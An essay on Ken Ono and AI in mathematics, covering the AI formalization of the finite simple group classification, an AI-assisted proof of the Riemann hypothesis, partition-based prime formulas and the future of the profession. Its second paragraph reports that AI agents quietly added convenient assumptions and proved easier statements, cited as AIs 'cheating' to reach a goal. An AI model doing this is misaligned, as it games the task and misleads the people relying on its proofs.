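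This was very fast. Georges Gonthier's team had taken more than six years to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, the first major step of the classification, according to Microsoft's *Theorem Proof Gains Acclaim*. A group led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalize four of the theorems in seven months. In September, 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a member of the group still thought the full classification was a very long way off. But about 1.2 million lines of Axiom's code came from an existing project called Qiuzhen-CFSG, which appears to be the Tsinghua group's code, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026).

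When given a theorem to prove, the agents repeatedly added a convenient assumption and proved the easier version. Lean can't catch this kind of mistake because the proof of the easier version is valid. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that depended on these proofs. Tao had told Live Science that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy" to reach it.

Axiom also found mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and missing conditions, but 34 deviations were noteworthy. 机器之心 reports that one lemma stated that two quantities were equal, but the agents found a group for which one was 1 when it should have been 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality fixed the lemma but broke a later argument that relied on the equality.

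The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which mathematicians use to show that no simple group is missing from the list. In any group, the elements that commute with a given element t form a subgroup called the centralizer of t. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that a group is unbalanced if, for some t of order 2, the centralizer's largest normal subgroup of odd order isn't contained in the whole group's largest normal subgroup of odd order. John Walter's 1986 argument assumed that a certain operation on one family of groups always led back to the same family. The agents found a counterexample, so the theorem needed another proof.

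Axiom consulted two specialists in the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, and a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976 gave the key idea for a new proof. The agents then proved a new theorem to complete it. Axiom's mathematicians later noticed a shorter proof that doesn't need the new theorem. The Unbalanced Group Theorem is true, but the classification, one of the largest results in mathematics, had relied for 40 years on a faulty argument for it.

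### Proofs that nobody can read

At 50 lines to a page, Axiom's proof would fill more than 860,000 pages. No one will read it, and outsiders may find it difficult even to run. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could compile the code only after the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

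Buzzard isn't troubled by the lack of readers. He told Live Science that some papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part. "Nobody understands the whole thing. And that's fine." He also pointed to the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough for any map. Its 1976 proof relied on a computer to check thousands of cases. People were very upset at the time, he said, but the theorem is now in textbooks. Marc Lackenby, a mathematician at Oxford, accepts that a verified AI proof would prove something, but wonders what the point would be if only a computer could follow it.

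The strength of Lackenby's objection depends on what people already understand. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had the ideas for a complicated proof but turned to Lean because he wasn't sure the proof was right, as Quanta Magazine (2021) reported. Specialists had likewise explained the ideas of the classification over several decades, and the formalization repaired their arguments and recorded which results depend on which. The objection is stronger when an AI finds the proof and no readable account exists, as happened at first with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematicians can then use the result, but they can't yet learn from the argument.

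Even if no one reads a proof, someone needs to have read the statement it proves. The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he has yet to meet anyone who claims to have carefully checked its definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. This is good evidence that no faulty definition left a simple group off the list, because the statement would then be false and the agents could not have proved it. But the theorem only says that every finite simple group is on the list, so it would still be true if the list accidentally contained something extra.

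*FormaTheoria* (2026), the Tsinghua group's paper, describes a program that reduces this risk by comparing the theorem with a statement written independently of the project and then running the proof through the kernel again. The Tsinghua researchers also proved the converse of one of their theorems, that every group on the list has the required property, which would expose any group that didn't belong. Axiom's agents did something similar when they proved that the Monster, the largest sporadic group, is simple.

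Ono told Physics Today that he wants a tool that can settle with "absolute confidence" whether a piece of mathematics is right or wrong, but he also wants to keep people involved. Lean comes close to this for the steps of a proof, apart from the small risk of a bug in its kernel. It helps less when a statement is false, because a failed search for a proof doesn't show that, and someone has to prove the negation. Ono is right to keep people involved, because they have to decide whether the formal statement is the one they meant. A reader can do this for the parity lemma in minutes from a few lines in the appendix, but somebody still has to read the 5,600 lines for the classification.

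## Asking good questions and the work left to mathematicians

Ono thinks mathematicians will still have work when machines can both find proofs and check them, because somebody has to decide what is worth proving. At the Berkeley symposium, Epoch AI asked him how much AI would reshape mathematical research, from zero (as much as a pocket calculator) to ten (researchers are obsolete). He answered seven, "maybe eight", and said researchers would never be obsolete "because an AI doesn't know how to generate good questions". Spelled out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

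1. Mathematics advances through questions that drive a theory.
2. Asking such questions takes a skill that few people have.
3. AI doesn't have this skill.
4. So mathematics will always need people who do.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the third premise describes AI in 2025 while the conclusion is about all future AI. Ono half conceded this when he said it would be "really a profound moment" if AI learned to ask good questions. The second premise also limits how many people the argument covers. Ono called those who can ask such questions "very special people" and said there aren't many. Most working mathematicians spend much of their time answering questions, often ones somebody else posed, so the argument gives them little reassurance.

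### Good questions and useful hallucinations

Ono said that a good question usually comes from humility. A mathematician who can't solve the problem they care about asks a "baby step question" that might help them understand it. He meant this kind of question, not the follow-up questions that chatbots offer at the end of an answer. A mathematician may ask 30 baby step questions over 20 or 30 years, and answering one rarely solves the big problem. Kummer's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem for regular primes was a step of this kind, and number theorists are still studying which primes are regular.

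Ono also defended hallucination. The word usually means a false statement that a model presents as fact, but he used it to mean a leap beyond what anyone has established. Pure mathematicians at their best are hallucinating too, he said, "and from time to time, we're right". Perhaps nine times out of ten the idea is a dumb question, but the mathematician has learned not to pursue it again. The important skill is telling a false leap from one that can't yet be ruled out, and Ono thought AI "isn't always great at that".

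The comparison leaves out that a mathematician who wonders whether something is true knows it is a guess, whereas a model that hallucinates in the usual sense states the guess as a fact. Formal verification removes some of this danger, because a model can guess freely if Lean rejects every bad proof, but verification can't show which true statements are interesting.

If a small step towards something harder counts as a good question, models already produce some. On the Saturday night in Berkeley, o4-mini impressed Ono partly by trying a toy version of his problem first. AxiomProver similarly reduced the parity conjecture to a simpler sum. In both cases a person had chosen the goal, so Ono's third premise is more plausible if it is about choosing goals, particularly goals that other people will want to pursue for decades.

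AI may learn to ask good questions more slowly than it learned to prove theorems, because a computer can score a proof at once, while finding out whether a question was good may take 20 years. Developers could train on substitutes, such as mathematicians' ratings of proposed questions, but nobody knows how well that would work.

### Why Ono joined the industry

In the summer of 2025, Ono worried about his own career. He told Physics Today that he wondered, if a model could look up everything except the last 3–5% of the effort behind a theorem, "Has my career come down to finding problems where that's all I could do?"

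He cheered up when he thought about how a research paper is produced. He estimated that working out the solution takes about 90% of the mental effort but fills perhaps a third of the paper. The rest repeats or frames what the field already knows. AI can help with much of that material, as well as with lemmas (smaller theorems used to prove a bigger one) and missing references, and he can check its work. He concluded that AI would take over "a large part of the heavy lift that was routine to us anyway" and leave people more time for the creative part.

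He said this gave him a new mission. He asked himself whether he would serve science better by writing 20 more papers that only people in his field would read "or by participating in this movement". He had several offers from Silicon Valley and chose Axiom.

He also changed his justification for pure mathematics. He told a newsletter for University of Virginia students that a few years ago he would have called it a search for beauty and truth. Now he says that developers need pure mathematicians' insistence on proving everything to teach models to check their work. Teaching models to check their work is also a good description of what Axiom does.

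Axiom's own papers don't fit the division of labour that reassured Ono. In the parity paper, AxiomProver produced the idea for the proof, while people supplied the geometric background and wrote the text. So the machine did part of the work that Ono counted among the 90%, and people did much of what he had called routine. He could correctly reply that a mathematician had asked the question. But his April 2026 argument, that AI mostly removes drudgery, was weaker, and his own company's results were already making it outdated.

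### AI that finds patterns

Ono distinguishes three kinds of AI. He describes language models as the librarian and tools such as AxiomProver as the verifier. The third kind looks for patterns that people can't spot, and he thinks it has perhaps produced AI's greatest successes in science. His example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold. In March 2026 Axiom released Axplorer, a pattern finder for scientists who suspect that a mathematical dataset contains a "needle in the haystack" but don't know how to look for it.

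His favourite example from his own research concerns prime numbers. William Craig, Jan-Willem van Ittersum and Ono published it in 2024 as *Integer Partitions Detect the Primes*, one of the papers recommended in Storytel's *The Language of the Universe*, a podcast episode with Ono. Their simplest formula uses two numbers, A and B, for each whole number n:

- To get A, take the partitions of n that use only one size of part, and add up how many parts each of them has.
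- To get B, take the partitions that use exactly two sizes. For each one, multiply the number of parts of one size by the number of parts of the other, then add up the results.

A number n of at least 2 is prime exactly when (n − 1)(n − 2)A = 8B. For n = 4, the partitions 4, 2+2 and 1+1+1+1 give A = 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, while 3+1 and 2+1+1 give B = 1 + 2 = 3. The left side is 42 and the right side is 24, so 4 isn't prime. For n = 5, A is 6 and B is 9, so both sides are 72.

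There are infinitely many such formulas. Ono compares them to a polynomial that grew out of Yuri Matiyasevich's work in the 1970s. When whole numbers are substituted for its variables, its positive values are exactly the primes. It has more than 20 variables, and producing a prime such as 37 requires finding the right value for each. The partition formulas go through the primes in order, but far too slowly to threaten internet security.

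Ono told Epoch AI that the first hints of these formulas came from computers that flagged a possible pattern, and that a few years earlier he would have thought such formulas impossible. He didn't name the software, which may not have been a language model. He said that a good partner gives you clues to conjectures. A partner that does this is already helping to ask the question, though here the mathematicians decided that the pattern mattered and proved it. This suggests that asking questions is less of an all-or-nothing skill than Ono's third premise implies.

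### Ten conjectures and eight days

AxiomProver had no part in choosing the questions in Chen, Ono and Zhang (2026), in *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*. Four mathematicians, Cristina Ballantine, George Beck, Brooke Feigon and Kathrin Maurischat, had studied sums of fractions built from partitions. For each part i of a partition, take the factor 1 + xⁱ, multiply these factors together, and divide 1 by the result. The partitions of 2 are 2 and 1+1, so their fractions are 1/(1 + x²) and 1/(1 + x)². Their sum is

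(2x² + 2x + 2) / ((1 + x)²(1 + x²)),

and the top and bottom have no common factor. For larger numbers, the terms that make up the top may all share a factor, which should first be cancelled. One conjecture says that after this step, nothing more will ever cancel.

The four mathematicians posted ten conjectures on 11 May 2026, and Ono's paper is dated 19 May. AxiomProver proved six of the ten, including the one about cancelling. That proof uses the complex numbers that make the denominator zero. At each of them, the terms of the numerator that don't vanish all point in the same direction in the complex plane, so they can't add up to zero, and the numerator and denominator can't share a factor. Much of the groundwork was in the earlier paper. Two of the six conjectures were known to be equivalent, and another needed a correction to its printed statement.

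The system also found that part of a seventh conjecture fails for n = 4, a case the conjecture was meant to exclude. The corrected version and three other conjectures are still open.

The appendix states that AxiomProver's task didn't include making conjectures. So the paper shows people asking questions and a machine answering them, which is how Ono expects the work to be divided, but it can't show that a machine would be bad at asking. It also makes the role of posing questions look less secure, because some of these conjectures lasted about a week, which is too short for a mathematician who needs questions that will occupy a field for years. A fair test of the third premise would have a model propose questions and see whether mathematicians choose to work on them.

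### The Riemann hypothesis

In May 2025 Epoch AI asked Ono whether a human, a human assisted by AI, or an AI would solve the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that limits how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from a known estimate. Ono didn't choose, but said he would like to see a proof in his lifetime. He dreamed that AI might help find a pattern leading to a proof, or to something close enough to establish the hypothesis's consequences. He said that probably 1,000 papers from the past 25 years prove results by assuming the hypothesis is true. He called it a "sledgehammer" because many of those results might need only a weaker tool.

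Eighteen months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's AI, Claude, proved the hypothesis itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week earlier forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. By the end of November, according to 凤凰网, Ono's company had announced a proof of the extended Riemann hypothesis, which is more general.

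Ono had described AI as a "copilot", and in Berkeley he had seen colleagues' eyes light up when they realised that it could be theirs. The word fits the earlier part of the work, because Alpöge guided the approach, and the answer to Epoch AI's question is probably "a human assisted by an AI". But Alpöge also says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so "copilot" does not fit the final stage. How much a less expert partner could have achieved with the same model is an open question. It matters to other mathematicians because a model that needs guidance from someone like Alpöge leaves more for people to do than one that needs only the statement of the problem.

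The proof also counts against another of Ono's ideas. He told the Virginia newsletter that niche questions had become easy for AI because a model can quickly find the five or six relevant papers. The hardest problems, he said, were those with a "crazy saturated" literature, where models get lost as if in a maze. Few problems have a more crowded literature than the Riemann hypothesis. Ono may have been right about earlier models, but mathematicians can't assume that a crowded literature will keep a problem out of AI's reach.

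Ono's argument about asking good questions still holds after the Riemann proof, because Bernhard Riemann posed the problem. The unit distance conjecture, the Erdős problems and the thousands of open problems that OpenAI gave its model in 2026 also test whether AI can answer questions that people have already judged worth asking. Ono seems to have made no public comment on the Riemann proof by early December, so it isn't known whether it changed his mind.

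### Solving and understanding

Other mathematicians defend their profession on different grounds. In Xinhua's *Acclaimed mathematician stresses human understanding of math in AI era* (2026), the Princeton number theorist Peter Sarnak says that the Riemann hypothesis has been "verified" but declines to call it proven. For him, something is a theorem only if people can understand it, explain it and "put it in a lecture". By the ordinary standard the hypothesis is proved, but Sarnak is still right that work remains, because mathematicians also want to know why it is true.

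In September 2026, twenty-five Fields medallists, including Terence Tao, made a related complaint in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark. They see solving a problem as only a proxy for understanding.

This is a stronger defence than Ono's because it doesn't depend on AI lacking any skill. Even if a model could ask the best questions and answer them all, a person who wanted to understand the answers would still have to do the thinking. But this defence doesn't guarantee that anyone will pay people to do that thinking. Ono's argument would, if it were right, because everyone would still need the people who ask the questions.

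Sarnak also worries about who owns the machines. He told Xinhua that companies could end up deciding what counts as a theorem if nobody else has powerful enough machines, and he asked whether they would start selling them to mathematicians. Ono would have to answer this because he works for such a company and because it affects his argument. A good question is worth less to someone who can't afford to have it answered, and a company with enough computing power can decide which questions get answered first. Ono wants AI to make it easier to enter a new field, and that depends on mathematicians outside the companies having access to AI.

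### A profession that might not exist

Jacob Tsimerman is one of the best-known mathematicians to predict an upheaval. At a press conference during the International Congress of Mathematicians on 23 July 2026, a high-school reporter asked the new prizewinners what they would tell students worried about AI. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, Tsimerman encouraged students to engage with AI but said of the profession, "I don't think it'll exist the way it exists right now." Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, was more optimistic. Tsimerman, like Ono, has gone into the AI industry. Howlett (2026) reports in *The summer AI ate math* that he took leave from academia to work at OpenAI.

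On 10 September, two days after OpenAI announced that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, Ken Ono spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at the University of California, Berkeley. "You might be graduating into a profession that might not even exist," he told them, or one very different from what they expected. "You need to brace." Quanta Magazine reports that the audience was angry and frustrated, and that he couldn't get through a single slide without more questions.

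Ono told them that mathematicians would do their "very best" to avoid the bleak future they imagined. A student, hands trembling, asked what that was. On Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted the exchange and wanted to know how Ono had replied, because the article doesn't include his answer.

This warning and the claim that mathematicians will "never be obsolete" can both be true, though they are hard to reconcile. Mathematics might always need a few people who ask exceptional questions while most of today's jobs disappear. That would be little comfort to a graduate student, who can't know yet whether they will be one of the few. It would also be a problem for mathematics, since by Ono's own account people learn to ask good questions through decades of trying to answer hard ones. If the ordinary jobs disappear, it isn't clear where those few would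 get their practice.

### What universities should teach

Ono bases his views on education on the claim that "knowledge has become cheap". He told Physics Today that current models of education, built around certification and grades, no longer make sense. He wants university presidents and provosts to rethink the curriculum now instead of trying to preserve it, and to train "what is truly human". He argues that people still have to "set the dials and adjudicate" in science, law and policy, and that advising young people to take up plumbing because it's safe amounts to giving up on them.

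YesPress' *The Professor Who Lost His Race With the Machine*, a write-up of a video interview, attributes to him the similar view that knowledge is easy to get, but using and verifying it has become hard. According to the write-up, he thinks people who try to stay ahead of AI will lose, so they should value the ability to form new concepts and connect ideas from different fields, which schools are bad at teaching.

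One sleepless night, for example, Ono asked a language model who at Stanford used mathematics in neuroscience, and whether any of it related to his own work. An hour later he was reading about brain cells that help us navigate and that form a virtual hexagonal lattice. He had studied lattices for years as a number theorist without knowing that they had anything to do with the brain, and he has since moved on to neuroscience textbooks. The model found the material, and his curiosity and knowledge of lattices made it useful.

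Ono dislikes the way many scientists use AI now. Those who use it publish three times as many papers as those who don't, he said, and "I don't champion that." He would rather they asked deeper questions. But universities hire and promote people largely on their papers, so a young mathematician who follows his advice may lose out to one who doesn't. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write that a language model can now produce a decent mathematical result within an hour, and propose that departments judge people more by their talks, discussions, oral examinations and mentoring. Ono's call to action has no comparable detail about hiring or about what a new curriculum would contain.

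Ono told Epoch AI that AI could help students analyse faulty proofs or tidy up clumsy ones. Sarnak wants blackboard lectures and handwritten exams until students finish their undergraduate degrees, because those who turn to AI after being stuck for 20 seconds never develop intuition. Ono's account of hallucination partly supports this view. If mathematicians learn which leaps to drop by making nine bad ones for every good one, students need to make many bad ones themselves before AI starts correcting them.
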